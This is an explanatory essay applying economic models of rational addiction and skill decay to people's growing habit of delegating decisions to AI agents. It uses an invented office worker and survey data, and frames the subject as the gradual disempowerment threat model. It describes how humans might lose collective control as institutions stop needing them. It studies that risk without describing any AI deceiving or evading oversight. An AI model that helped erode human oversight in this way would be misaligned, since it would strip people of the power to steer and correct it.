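# Gradual human disempowerment modelled as a habit of delegating decisions to AI

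## What is gradual disempowerment, and why might it begin as a consumer habit?

Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence over society. People, firms and governments hand one task or decision after another to AI systems because the systems do it better or more cheaply, and eventually people can no longer steer the outcome. The term comes from a January 2025 paper by a group of AI researchers. Most earlier writing on the dangers of advanced AI was about deliberate misuse or a system that seizes power abruptly. Economists have long studied a related pattern in goods such as cigarettes, where use today increases the desire to use them tomorrow. If delegating decisions to AI works the same way, some of their results may apply to it.

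Ruth, an invented but ordinary insurance office worker, starts by asking an assistant on her phone for directions. It is right nearly every time, and she stops looking at maps. Then she lets it compare prices on a washing machine, and later order the groceries. Months later, she gives it access to her email and bank account so that it can watch her bills. Products like this exist. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a December 2026 announcement, describes an agent that catches an unexpected rise in the internet bill and looks for a better deal. It can also notice that a television bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, and start a refund request once the user approves.

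At each step Ruth weighs the time she saves against the risk of a poor choice, and each time she is right to continue. After a year the assistant handles most of her household's affairs, and she doesn't know what a fair price for broadband is. Delegation means letting an AI system make a decision or do a task that the person would otherwise do. Ruth's reliance is the share of her decisions and tasks that currently goes through AI.

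### Why institutions have served people so far

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain why economies, states and cultures have, on the whole, given people a fair amount of what they want. One reason it gives is that people steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting. The more important reason is that the systems have needed people in order to function. An economy needs workers, and their wages make them customers. A state needs taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse an order. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers, which limits how badly it can treat them. Oil states are a partial precedent for a system that needs people less, since a government funded by oil has less reason to listen to its citizens than one funded by their taxes.

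AI weakens that need. If machines do most of the work, wages stop being the main source of household income, and a state that taxes AI profits depends less on having a productive population. The economy could grow and crime could fall while human wishes had less and less influence on either. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to obtain land, energy and other necessities. The process ends with people "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". They think this could be effectively irreversible, because the same pressures act on every institution that might otherwise correct the others. Their argument is based on incentives and historical parallels, and doesn't include a measurement of how fast people are losing influence.

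Household spending makes up around 70% of US GDP, according to a figure Kulveit and colleagues cite, so what people buy largely determines what the economy produces. Boycotts and ethical shopping are the visible part of this influence, but Kulveit and colleagues give more weight to ordinary purchases, which reveal preferences people never put into words. In early 2025, they judged that people had delegated only a small number of these choices, to software for product recommendation, trading and logistics.

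Consumers could lose influence because falling wages leave them less to spend, or because software makes more of their choices. The paper mostly discusses wages. It says little about how shoppers would come to delegate their choices, beyond remarking that individuals will find more and more personal benefit in AI. A model of habit might explain how this would happen.

### Three losses that can come apart

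Talk of disempowerment tends to run together several things that could happen to Ruth and to the country she lives in.

She may lose the skill to decide unaided. If she has not compared insurance policies for three years, she will probably do it badly. Kulveit and colleagues describe a version of this that starts before AI takes over a task, because people have less reason to learn work they expect a machine to do soon, and employers have less reason to teach it.

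She may also lose the practical option to stop delegating, even while her skill is intact. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with needing a lawyer to deal with the legal system. Once enough of social and cultural life runs through AI, staying out becomes difficult. The same could happen with shopping. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on a standard by which customers' agents would deal directly with shops' agents. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, expects the market to move away from agents that work through websites as a human would. Shops may well keep good websites for human visitors anyway, but if they let those sites decay, a shopper who is still able to choose a washing machine herself will have nowhere convenient to do it.

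People can also lose collective control, so that the economy, the state and the culture respond less and less to their votes, protests and spending. This is what Kulveit and colleagues mean by an existential catastrophe.

People can lose a skill without losing collective control. Most people in rich countries could not grow their own food, yet they still regulate farms. A society may need only a modest number of people who understand a subject well, provided the others can find and trust them. Conversely, a population of excellent decision-makers could lose its influence simply because nobody needed its labour or taxes any more. So a study showing that AI users forget how to do something is evidence of gradual disempowerment only with a further premise, for instance that people who cannot judge a decision cannot supervise the system that makes it.

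### Habit as a stock that fills and fades

Economists say a person has a habit when past use of a good makes them want to use it more now. They represent past use as a habit stock, a running total that grows with each use and fades over time.

Suppose Ruth delegates 10 decisions a week, and a fifth of the stock fades each week. After one week the stock is 10. After two it is 18, since 8 remain and 10 are new, and after three it is 24.4. Growth slows because a larger stock loses more each week, and it stops at 50, where the stock loses 10 a week and gains 10. This level is a steady state, meaning that the stock stays there once it reaches it. It is also stable, meaning that the stock returns to it after a small change. If a busy holiday pushes the stock up to 60, it falls to 58 the next week and keeps falling towards 50. If Ruth stops using the assistant, the stock halves in about three weeks.

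So far the stock only records what Ruth does. It becomes a habit when it affects her choices. If she delegates 5 decisions a week for their own sake, plus one more for every 10 points in the stock, she again settles at a stock of 50 and 10 decisions a week, but habit now accounts for half of those decisions. If the pull of habit is stronger, at one extra decision for every 4 points, the stock loses a fifth of itself each week but gains a quarter, plus the original 5, so it cannot settle. Ruth's reliance climbs until she has no decisions left to delegate. These numbers are made up, and Ruth does not look ahead at all in this example, but the serious models also include the opposing effects of a habit's pull and its fading.

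Skill also works like a stock, with practice as the inflow. *The Comfort Trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example in which a person delegates 3% of a skill each day and practises 1%, and ability settles at about 25% of its peak. This follows if delegation removes 3% of the remaining skill each day and practice restores 1% of the missing skill, because the loss and gain are equal at a quarter of the peak. Doubling the practice raises the resting point to 40%. The daily rates are illustrative, not estimates of how quickly real skills decay.

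Ruth's discount rate is how fast her concern for costs and benefits falls as they get further into the future. At a rate of 5% a year, she treats a $100 loss ten years away like a $61 loss today, and at 20% a year, like a $16 loss. Delegation saves her time now, while any loss of skill hurts her later, so a higher discount rate makes delegation look better to her.

An externality is an effect of Ruth's choice on other people that she does not take into account. Suppose the local bank closes its counter because customers like Ruth now send agents. Her neighbour, who preferred to talk to a person, is worse off, and Ruth did not consider that when she chose to use an agent. Ruth's own fading skill is not an externality, because the loss falls on her. If she were patient enough to care about the distant future as much as about today, she would protect her skill better but could still overlook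 her neighbour.

### How far delegation had gone by late 2026

The best data series on AI use at work comes from the polling company Gallup, which regularly asks large samples of US employees how often they use AI. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* page gives the latest figures. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* and the later *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* give the earlier ones.

| Survey | Daily | A few times a week or more | A few times a year or more |
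|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 8% | 19% | 40% |
| August 2025 | 10% | 23% | 45% |
| February 2026 | 13% | 28% | 50% |
| August 2026 | 16% | 32% | 53% |

Daily use doubled in a little over a year, while the share who use AI at all rose by about a third, so daily users went from one in five of all users to three in ten. Habit would produce that pattern, but so would better tools or a manager who wants them used. Gallup finds that employees with strong support from their manager are 1.7 times as likely to use AI frequently. Also, not all use is delegation. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing, yet most report no change in mental effort. That is a little surprising if they have handed over the hard part of the job, though people may be poor judges of their own effort.

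Personal agents are closer to Ruth's case. Meta opened its agent, Muse, to users in the United States and Canada on 8 September 2026. Six weeks later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people had set one up, about 3% of the two countries' population. Osmonbekov reports that he also said a quarter of them used it daily and that shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200. Returning to an agent is a stronger sign of reliance than setting one up. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reports that, in internal data from the first weeks after the launch, just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week.

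OpenAI's competing agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user lets them access. In December OpenAI extended them from subscribers paying $100 a month to those paying $20, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026). Subscribers in the United States can approve a Dot's purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, a payment feature, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026). Approval gives the customer a useful veto, but much less control than choosing for herself, because the agent has already decided which offer she sees.

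Most people have not gone nearly so far. *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) describes a survey of 7,675 people in which 8% of US adults used AI agents and 18% called them a good idea, although 40% would let one act for them. Bank of America found that 72% of Americans did not plan to use AI for their holiday shopping. *Tech companies want AI to shop for you* (Sataua, 2026) attributes this to distrust and a wish to keep presents personal.

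We may learn more from the order in which people hand control to AI than from how much they hand over. Webster (2026) writes in *Who Really Wants an AI Personal Assistant?* that consumers give up control "one key at a time", and experience with AI helps predict who is ready first. This could be because delegating to AI makes people more likely to delegate again, but it fits equally well with enthusiasts trying everything early. Survey data of this kind cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

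### What a model of demand can and cannot cover

Kulveit and colleagues hold that disempowerment could happen simply because individuals and institutions follow their local incentives. This is a claim about choices, so a model of demand is one way to check it. An economist building such a model has to state what Ruth knows, how much she cares about later years, and how delegating today changes what she wants or can do tomorrow. The economist can then work out whether her sensible choices lead her to settle at a moderate level of delegation or at one she would have paid to avoid. The best-known candidate is Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's rational-addiction model, in which a person who foresees the consequences may still choose a growing habit.

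Disempowerment through habit also requires fewer assumptions about technology than most other routes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies their shared assumption that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. Habit could keep reliance on AI rising for some time even if AI stopped improving tomorrow, because the stock of habit would still be growing.

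Nobody appears to have estimated a rational-addiction model on data about AI delegation, so applying the theory to assistants is an extrapolation from cigarettes. The model also treats skill as a stock that fades, which fits an adult who once had the skill but not a child who grows up with an assistant and never acquires it. Adding up the choices of many people like Ruth requires separate models of collective control, because her demand curve leaves out how her choices affect other people.

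The habit model's largest omission is everyone who adopts AI for reasons other than wanting it. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on close human oversight to fall behind rivals that give it up, perhaps to the point of going out of business. They expect governments to face similar pressure from other governments in defence and economic planning. Under such pressure, even a board of directors that disliked AI might adopt it. Much of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* would therefore still hold if consumers were found to form only weak habits, since competition could lead firms and governments to adopt AI without any habit.

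## How can a rational person choose a habit that keeps growing?

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, describe a smoker who knows how today's cigarette will affect his health and tomorrow's craving, counts both effects against smoking it, and smokes because he still values the cigarette more. They call him rational if he makes one consistent plan for his life and keeps to it, and his underlying tastes stay the same. They call him potentially addicted if using more of a good now leads him to use more of it later. This definition is deliberately wide, and their examples include work, music, television and religion as well as cocaine.

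### Habits without a change of taste

The idea that a habit can grow while tastes stay fixed is older than the 1988 model. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, took up a remark by the Victorian economist Alfred Marshall that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it becomes. They thought that listening builds a skill, which they called consumption capital, so that an hour of music gives the man more than it used to. Because the same enjoyment now takes him less time, he listens more, which they called a beneficial addiction. With a harmful addiction, such as heroin, past use lowers the capital. Each dose gives less euphoria, so a user who is unwilling to go without takes more.

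Stigler and Becker also treated ordinary habit as a way to save on the cost of making decisions, which is closer to delegation than their writing on heroin is. A shopper can stay with one supplier and only occasionally check for a better price. If a search costs C, a purchase costs p, and her price drifts above the best available one at a rate g between purchases, her cheapest plan is to search once every √(2C/gp) purchases. Suppose Ruth pays $50 a month for broadband, the drift is 1% a month, and she values the effort of comparing offers at $20. She should compare them about every nine months. If an assistant reduced that effort to $1, she should compare them every two months. She would then have swapped the habit of staying with her supplier for a habit of using the assistant.

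Becker and Murphy built on earlier mathematics. Harl Ryder and Geoffrey Heal introduced adjacent complementarity in a 1973 paper on economic growth. It is the condition under which using more of a good now leads a forward-looking person to use more of it later. Marcel Boyer and Laurence Iannaccone first connected it with addiction in the 1980s. Iannaccone's doctoral thesis had applied a similar model to religious participation. Becker and Murphy mainly added unstable steady states and an explanation of why people give up strong habits abruptly.

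### The full price

The model's two main quantities are current use, c, and the habit stock, S. Current use adds to the stock, which fades at rate d, so S changes at the rate c − d·S. The smoker's wellbeing depends on c, S and everything else he buys. His earnings may also depend on S, if smoking makes him ill.

A cigarette therefore costs him more than the shop charges. Becker and Murphy define its full price as the money price plus the value today of all the future harm from adding to his stock. Suppose each unit of stock does $1 of harm a year, a fraction d = 0.2 of the stock fades each year, and one cigarette adds one unit. The future harm is then worth 1/(r + d) dollars today, where r is his discount rate. This is $4 at a discount rate of 5% a year and $1.43 at 50%. An impatient smoker foresees the same illness as a patient one but gives it less weight.

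### When past use raises present use

Whether a habit forms depends on how the value of a cigarette and its full price change as the stock builds up. Near a steady state, three numbers describe this:

- a_cS is the pull of habit, meaning how much an extra unit of stock adds to the value of one more cigarette.
- a_SS is negative and measures how fast the damage mounts. If it is −0.2, each unit of stock hurts more than the one before.
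- a_cc is also negative and measures how quickly a person tires of extra cigarettes at any one time.

A larger stock makes the next cigarette more welcome. It also makes any further addition to the stock more harmful, and a smoker who looks ahead treats that as a rise in the full price. Adjacent complementarity holds when the pull is stronger than the rise in price:

(r + 2d)·a_cS > −a_SS

Raising either r or d strengthens the habit, because each reduces the future harm that counts in the decision. Craving alone is therefore not always enough to produce a habit in this sense. Two people may feel the same craving, and one may resist it because they care more about the years ahead. For someone who ignores the future altogether, r is infinite and any craving is enough.

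A habit can still settle down. Its steady state is stable only if the following number is positive:

B = d(r + d) + a_SS/a_cc + (r + 2d)·a_cS/a_cc

As in Ruth's weekly arithmetic, the habit's pull works against its fading. Ruth followed a fixed rule, whereas this person looks ahead to decide how far to give in to the pull.

Some invented numbers show how the two tests work together. Let d = 0.2 a year, a_cc = −1 and a_SS = −0.2.

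| Discount rate r | Pull a_cS | (r + 2d)·a_cS, to compare with 0.2 | B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.07 | A habit that settles |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.36 | −0.02 | A habit that does not settle |
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.07 | No habit |

In the first case, ten extra units of stock raise use by about 0.9 a year, while fading removes 2, so the stock drifts back. In the second, ten extra units raise use by 2.4, so the stock keeps growing. In the third, the person feels the same strong pull as in the second but cuts down slightly when his stock is high.

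With the pull at 0.4, there is no habit at discount rates below 10%, a stable habit between 10% and 40%, and an unstable one above 40%. These rates are high for a person with decades to live. But Becker and Murphy point out that someone who doesn't discount the future still has limited years in which to suffer the consequences, so they approximate his effective discount rate as one divided by the years he has left. On these numbers, a person with fewer than ten years to live would form the habit even with no impatience.

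If preferences are concave, the formulas also limit how fast a foreseen habit can run away. Concavity roughly means that extra use and extra stock bring worsening returns in any combination, and in the example it requires a_cS to be below about 0.45. The gap between the stock and its unstable steady state can then grow at no more than half the discount rate, so at a discount rate of 5% a year it takes at least 28 years to double. In the table's unstable case, the gap doubles about every 16 years, and raising the pull from 0.4 to 0.44 cuts that to four. A person who knowingly chooses a fast runaway habit must therefore be very impatient or have preferences that are not concave.

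### Why there are two groups, and why people quit abruptly

Suppose an unstable steady state lies at a stock of 50. A smoker at 45 smokes slightly less than it would take to maintain his stock, so the stock shrinks, he wants to smoke less, and he eventually stops. A smoker at 55 smokes slightly more than it would take, so his stock and his desire to smoke both grow. In the simplest version of the model his smoking would then grow without limit, so Becker and Murphy suggest a term that weakens the stock's effect on his desire to smoke as the stock becomes large. This adds a second, stable steady state at a high level of use.

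People who start out almost alike can therefore end up using very little or using heavily, and few stay in between for long. Becker and Murphy cite cigarettes and cocaine as examples. Drinkers are spread more evenly, presumably because alcohol isn't addictive for many of them.

A temporary event can push a person past the threshold above which a habit keeps growing. Becker and Murphy use the example of a soldier who takes up heroin under stress in Vietnam. By the time the stress ends, his stock of past consumption may be high enough for him to continue, although he would have abstained if he had never been sent. They acknowledge that most veterans gave up drugs after coming home.

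Abrupt quitting requires a still stronger pull, one that makes preferences no longer concave. Planned use then jumps at a critical stock. Today's cigarette is worth a lot to someone who will be smoking heavily next year and little to someone who is about to stop, so it can make sense to smoke heavily or to quit, but not to settle in between. When a price rise or a health scare moves the smoker from just above the critical stock to just below it, his best plan changes from heavy smoking to none. Becker and Murphy, whose explanation doesn't rely on weak will, conclude that rational people end strong addictions only by going "cold turkey", accepting a large loss now for a larger gain later.

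### Permanent and temporary prices

In this model, use at different dates is complementary, meaning that smoking next year makes smoking today more worthwhile. A smoker who expects cigarettes to be expensive next year plans to smoke less then, which gives him less reason to smoke now.

In the table's stable case, suppose the price rises by enough to make a person with no habit smoke one fewer cigarette a day. If the rise lasts only a few days, the habitual smoker also cuts down by about one. If he knows the rise is permanent, he cuts down by 1.14 at once, and the extra 0.14 is due entirely to his looking ahead. His stock then falls, his craving falls with it, and he ends up smoking two fewer a day. The remaining gap halves every six years, so data from only the first year would understate how much price affects addicts.

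In the 1988 model, a lasting price rise lowers consumption of a harmful addictive good partly by reducing the stock of past use that creates the demand. Stigler and Becker had concluded the opposite in 1977. In their account, heroin use grows with exposure only when the user is insensitive to price, so a tax would mainly take money from addicts without changing their use.

A temporary change, such as a brief price cut, can also have permanent effects if the steady state is unstable, because the initial shift grows over time instead of dying out as it would near a stable one. A free trial that carries someone past the unstable steady state could matter more in the long run than a small permanent discount that doesn't.

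### From cigarettes to delegation

None of these economists wrote about AI assistants. To extend their model to Ruth, let c be the number of decisions she hands over in a given period and S the habit stock from her past delegation. The money price is what she pays for the assistant.

Past delegation raises the value of the next delegation for two reasons. Her unaided skill has faded, so comparing insurance policies herself now takes an evening instead of half an hour. The assistant also already has access to her email and bank account and has a record of what she usually buys. Both contribute to a_cS, but they may fade at different rates, because a skill can decay in months while the connection to her bank lasts until somebody removes it.

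Delegating decisions harms Ruth later when the assistant is wrong or unavailable, and at work if she is paid for her judgement. Becker and Murphy note that drunkenness damages productivity far more in some jobs than in others, and the same should be true of delegation. Forgetting how to read a map does Ruth little harm, but she might miss a promotion if she forgets how to assess an insurance policy. She can also reduce the stock, for instance by practising. In the model, people put more effort into this the larger their stock is, because each unit does more harm.

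The habit may equally be beneficial, as it is for Marshall's music lover. Ruth may learn what to ask for, which tasks the assistant does badly and how to check its work, so that each further delegation goes better. The test for adjacent complementarity depends on how fast the effects of the stock change, not on whether they are good or bad. Someone who sees only that Ruth's reliance is rising therefore can't tell whether the habit is harming or helping her. Impatience raises demand for a harmful good, because the harm comes later, and lowers demand for a beneficial one, because the benefit comes later. An impatient Ruth would delegate too readily where delegating erodes her skill and put too little effort into learning to direct the assistant well.

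A good deal depends on a_SS, which measures how fast the damage accelerates. If losing the last of a skill hurts Ruth much more than losing the first part, because she can no longer notice when the assistant is wrong, she will hold back as her reliance grows, provided she is far-sighted. But she can't lose more skill than she has, so once most of it has gone, further delegation may do little additional harm, and a_SS is then close to zero. Any pull then satisfies the test for a habit, and preferences are no longer concave, so the limit on runaway growth doesn't apply. Becker and Murphy use this case, a_SS = 0, to illustrate abrupt quitting. They put a ceiling on use, as Ruth's finite number of decisions would, and find that at the critical stock a person does best either to abstain or to go straight to the ceiling. With d = 0.2 and a pull of 0.3, even someone with a discount rate of 5% would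 face this all-or-nothing choice. Whether damage from lost skill accelerates or levels off may therefore matter more than how patient people are.

If delegation divided people as cigarettes do, surveys should show many who hardly use AI, many who use it constantly and few in between. Gallup's August 2026 figures for US employees don't show that pattern yet. About 16% used AI at work daily, 47% used it less than a few times a year or never, and 37% fell in between. But the model predicts where people's habits settle, and most of these employees hadn't been using AI long enough for that to happen.

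Ruth pays a flat monthly subscription, so delegating one more decision costs her no money, and the main drawbacks are the risk of error and the later harm from the habit. A lower subscription affects whether she signs up more than how much she delegates afterwards. Better quality at the same subscription makes delegating every decision more attractive, much like a permanent price cut. The model therefore implies that if Ruth expects much better assistants next year, she should delegate more this year, because she expects to be a heavy user anyway and the groundwork will be useful then. She should delegate less now if she expects her provider to raise its charges sharply once customers depend on it.

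Ruth's reliance could also go in cycles. Becker and Murphy explain cycles of overeating and dieting with two stocks. Appetite builds and fades quickly, while body weight changes slowly and discourages eating. For Ruth, convenience might act like appetite, and memories of botched purchases, which build up slowly, might act like weight. She would delegate heavily, lose confidence in the AI, go back to making her own decisions, and start delegating again once the memories had faded.

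### The dispute over "rational"

Becker and Murphy call their own concept of rationality weak. It sets no upper limit on the discount rate, and as the rate rises towards infinity, it becomes "rational" to ignore the future completely. They ask whether someone who ignores the future should be called rational. Their point about limited lifetimes is a partial answer, which works better for an old man who takes up smoking than for a teenager.

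Calling an addiction rational has consequences for policy. The Cato Institute's *Smoking Internalities* describes the standard argument that even an addicted consumer smokes only if the benefits exceed all the costs, including those of the future cigarettes he is committing himself to. Unless he harms others, the government then has no reason to interfere. Becker and Murphy accept that many addicts are unhappy, often because of a death or a divorce that started the habit, but argue that they would be even unhappier if someone stopped them. Applied to Ruth, this reasoning is uncomfortable for anyone worried about gradual disempowerment. She could lose most of her skills and delegate nearly everything, and she would still never have paid in advance to prevent this. Any objection would have to rest on an externality, such as her neighbour's loss of the bank counter, or on a flaw in her planning.

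Rogeberg (2004), in *Taking Absurd Theories Seriously*, objects that the smoker would have to estimate how each cigarette affects every future stock, forecast prices, social norms and regulations, and plan his optimal consumption moment by moment for the rest of his life. Economists use mathematics because people handle such trade-offs badly without it, so it is strange to assume that smokers handle them well. Rogeberg also complains that the framework is too flexible. Economists have used it to produce rising, falling, cyclical and even chaotic patterns of use, so matching an observed pattern is poor evidence that the mechanism is right.

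The philosopher Jon Elster, who reviewed one of Becker's books in *More than Enough* (1997), has a more basic objection. According to Rogeberg, Elster's chief claim in that review and in later work is that Becker's theories are conceptually incoherent. Rogeberg has disputed this and objects instead that the theory describes nobody. Neither objection requires addicts to be helpless. The contributors to Elster and Skog's collection *Getting hooked* (1999) agree that addicts make choices and respond to incentives, but reject Becker's view that addiction results from rational choice. Skog's own chapter begins with an addict who says he would like to stop but carries on, and who therefore seems not to be acting on his own preferences.

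Bernheim and Rangel (2002), in *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes*, report that in 2000, 70% of current smokers wanted to quit completely and 41% stopped for at least a day in an attempt to do so, but only 4.7% managed more than three months. Becker and Murphy argue that because quitting is painful and nobody knows in advance which method will suit them, a rational person will try several and fail. They compare the smoker who wants to stop but can't with a single person who wants to marry but can't. This is a fair explanation of failed attempts, but it is much weaker for other behaviour that Bernheim and Rangel describe, such as addicts who call their drug use a mistake while they are using, or drinkers who take disulfiram, a medicine that makes alcohol sickening, to keep themselves from drinking later. Someone with a single consistent plan has no need to restrain their future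 behaviour, which is why many economists turned to models of present bias.

Murphy has defended the model mainly by pointing to its predictions. In an interview, The Region's *Kevin M. Murphy* (2009), he explained that if smokers ignored the future, an expected price rise would have no effect on smoking today. On a scale where 0 is no response and 1 is the fully rational response, he put the response in his and Becker's data at about 0.7 or 0.75. He called this "a 75 percent victory" and thought it would make the model useful, though not perfect.

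Correctly predicting how smokers respond to prices doesn't establish that they are better off smoking. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (Gruber and Koszegi, 2000) replaced the smoker's consistent preferences with inconsistent ones and left the rest of the model alone. The revised model still predicted that smokers would respond to future prices, but the best cigarette tax was at least a dollar a pack higher. Rogeberg argues more generally that claiming only that people behave "as if" they were solving the problem in a model may be good enough for a forecast, but can't support conclusions about welfare unless people really face that problem. Milton Friedman, the economist most associated with the "as if" defence, also warned against drawing conclusions about welfare from a theory that merely predicts well.

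When Melberg and Røgeberg (2010), in *Rational addiction theory*, surveyed academics who had contributed to the literature, a majority called the theory a success story and also thought the empirical evidence weak. Nordberg and Røgeberg (2005), in *A defence of absurd theories in economics*, argue that plainly false assumptions can be a convenient way to bundle facts together, provided that economists draw only the implications of those facts. By that standard, if subscribers delegated less when they expected higher charges, an economist could use the model to forecast Ruth's reliance, but would have no grounds for telling her that it was good for her.

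## Why would someone who foresees the cost still hand over decisions to AI?

In Becker and Murphy's model, a habit can do almost any kind of good or harm. In two later models, the harm is specifically lost skill. A person who uses AI gets more done today but misses the practice that keeps her good at the work, and she knows this when she decides. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, show that she may still choose a path that leaves her less productive than she was before she had AI. Fudenberg and Levine (2026), in *Taking the Easy Way Out*, add the effort of resisting temptation and find that AI can then make a person worse off even if she never uses it.

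### A worker who sees the loss coming

Suppose Ruth assesses claims at her insurance office. Her skill is S, and she hands a share u of the work to AI, from 0 for none of it to 1 for all of it. In Caosun and Aral's model, her output is

y = (1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

The term (1 − u)S is the work she still does herself, and the rest is the AI's contribution. α is the gain anyone would get from the tool, however little they know about claims. β measures how much the AI's contribution depends on the user's skill. For instance, an experienced assessor notices when the AI has misread a policy. γ makes each further handover a little less useful than the one before.

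Her skill follows how much she practises:

rate of change of S = κ × (full skill × (1 − u) − S)

If Ruth does all the work herself, she reaches full skill and keeps it. If she hands over a quarter of it, her skill drifts towards three quarters of the full level. The rate κ sets how fast her skill changes. At 0.3 a year, half the remaining gap closes in about 2.3 years, whether she is losing skill or regaining it.

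The arithmetic is easiest in the neutral case, where β = 1 and output simplifies to S + αu − γu². For illustration, suppose full skill, α and γ all equal 1, κ is 0.3, and Ruth discounts the future at 10% a year.

The first small piece of work that Ruth hands over gains her α at once, but it also slows the upkeep of her skill. The value today of that loss is κ/(r + κ), where r is her discount rate. This is like the full price of a cigarette, with lost practice in place of illness. With κ at 0.3 and r at 0.1, the loss is 0.75, so Ruth uses AI only if α is above 0.75. If α is 1, she keeps handing over work until the gain from the next piece falls to 0.75, which happens when u is 0.125.

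Her output jumps from 1 to 1.11. Then her skill declines towards 0.875 and her output towards 0.98, though her output takes nearly seven years to drop below its starting level. At her discount rate, the whole path is worth 10.16 to her, compared with 10 if she had never used AI. She has accepted a permanent loss of 1.6% in return for several better years at the start, and her reasoning is sound. Caosun and Aral use the term "steady-state loss" for AI use that is worthwhile over the whole path but leaves the worker less productive in the end than before adoption.

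In the neutral case, steady-state loss occurs when α lies between 0.75 and 1.25. Below that range the tool is not worth using, and above it the AI adds enough to make up for the lost skill even in the long run. The range narrows as Ruth becomes more patient, and someone who cared equally about every future year would never accept such a loss. The result doesn't depend on this formula. Caosun and Aral prove a general version in which a little AI use lowers long-run output whenever the immediate gain is smaller than the eventual loss from reduced skill.

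The lasting loss of skill doesn't depend on habit either. In the neutral case, Ruth hands over an eighth of her work on the first day and the same share ten years later. Her missing skill is a stock of past delegation, but it doesn't affect how much she delegates now. If β is above 1, losing skill makes the AI less useful to her, so she goes back to doing more herself. Past delegation makes her want to delegate more only when β is below 1, which fits Becker and Murphy's definition of addiction. Evidence that delegation isn't habit-forming would therefore not rule out a lasting loss of skill.

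Someone who foresees the cost does delegate somewhat less. In the related model of *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), workers choose how much effort to put in alongside the AI. A low-skilled worker who looks ahead tries harder than one who thinks only of today, because effort may raise her skill. But her effort still falls as the AI becomes more helpful.

### When a manager makes the choice

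Suppose that Ruth's manager decides how much AI the team uses and expects to leave in about three years. Caosun and Aral represent this with a discount rate of 0.33. The manager values the skill lost through the first handover at 0.48, while Ruth values it at 0.75, so the manager has Ruth hand over about twice as much as she would choose to.

| Who chooses | AI use | Output at first | Output in the end | Skill in the end | Total value to Ruth |
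|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI available | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| Ruth | 0.125 | 1.11 | 0.98 | 0.875 | 10.16 |
| Her manager | 0.26 | 1.19 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 9.97 |

Ruth still discounts at 10%, and by her own valuation she now gets less than if AI had never arrived. Caosun and Aral call this the augmentation trap. In this model, Ruth would never have chosen it for herself, because she could always have used no AI and kept her 10.

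The loss is very small in this example, about 0.3%, and it appears only if the manager's discount rate is above 30%. A manager who planned to stay for four years would leave Ruth slightly better off than with no AI, though still worse off than if she had chosen. The timing of the loss is perhaps more interesting than its size, because the manager's record shows only the gain. When the manager leaves after three years, the team's output is still about 4% above where it started, and it doesn't fall below its starting level for another year and a half.

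The manager can make Ruth delegate to AI without ordering her to, by setting a production target she can meet only by delegating. Ruth may even set herself such a target if her next promotion depends on this quarter's output.

A patient employer can also push Ruth into the trap, because the firm ignores part of what her skill is worth to her. The skill may help her get a job elsewhere, or she may like understanding her work. Suppose, in the neutral case, that the manager is exactly as patient as Ruth and so has her hand over an eighth of the work. She is worse off than with no AI if her skill is worth more than a sixth as much to her outside the job as inside it. If it is worth more than a third as much, she would choose not to use AI at all. One sixth is a low threshold for anyone who might want to change employers, so this problem could be more common than that of managers who are about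 to leave.

*The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) extends the model to a firm with junior and senior staff and managers who look three years ahead. Juniors become senior only by practising on work that the AI can't do, and there is less of that work every year. In the baseline, the firm loses nothing until it runs short of seniors in 2032. The loss then reaches 1.5% of the firm's work by 2035 and 9% by 2050. Although these dates depend on Catrinescu's assumed adoption curve and on how fast AI systems absorb experts' knowledge, which nobody has measured, the delay is longer than most managers stay in their jobs.

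There is little evidence for the original model so far. Caosun and Aral used US data on how much judgement an occupation requires as a stand-in for β. This measure correctly sorted five experiments into three where weaker workers gained more from AI and two where stronger workers did. That supports the distinction between α and β, but doesn't test how skill changes over the years. The model also assumes that using AI always reduces skill on balance, so it leaves out whatever Ruth learns about directing and checking the AI.

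The model also holds α fixed, although AI systems keep improving. If α rises above 1.25 in the neutral case, Ruth's long-run output is higher than it was before AI, but she also hands over more. At an α of 2.75 she hands over everything, her output settles at 1.75, and her skill falls to zero. Caosun and Aral classify this kind of full automation as beneficial, with data entry as an example. It does increase output, but someone worried about gradual disempowerment might find it more concerning than a 1.6% loss, because Ruth could no longer check a single claim.

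### Why experts and novices can drift apart

When β is low, the AI does roughly the same job for everyone, so it helps a novice more than an expert. The novice hands over more work, practises less, and has even more reason to delegate the following year, while the expert hands over little and keeps improving.

A simplified version of the model shows why foresight need not prevent this. Suppose the AI produces 0.8 for any user, an expert produces 1 unaided, and κ and Ruth's discount rate are 0.3 and 10% as before. Leaving everything to the AI is worth 8 to anyone. Doing the work unaided is worth 10 to an expert but only 7.5 to a complete beginner, who would have to go through years of poor output first. The expert therefore practises, while the beginner delegates and never learns, because each chooses the option worth more to them.

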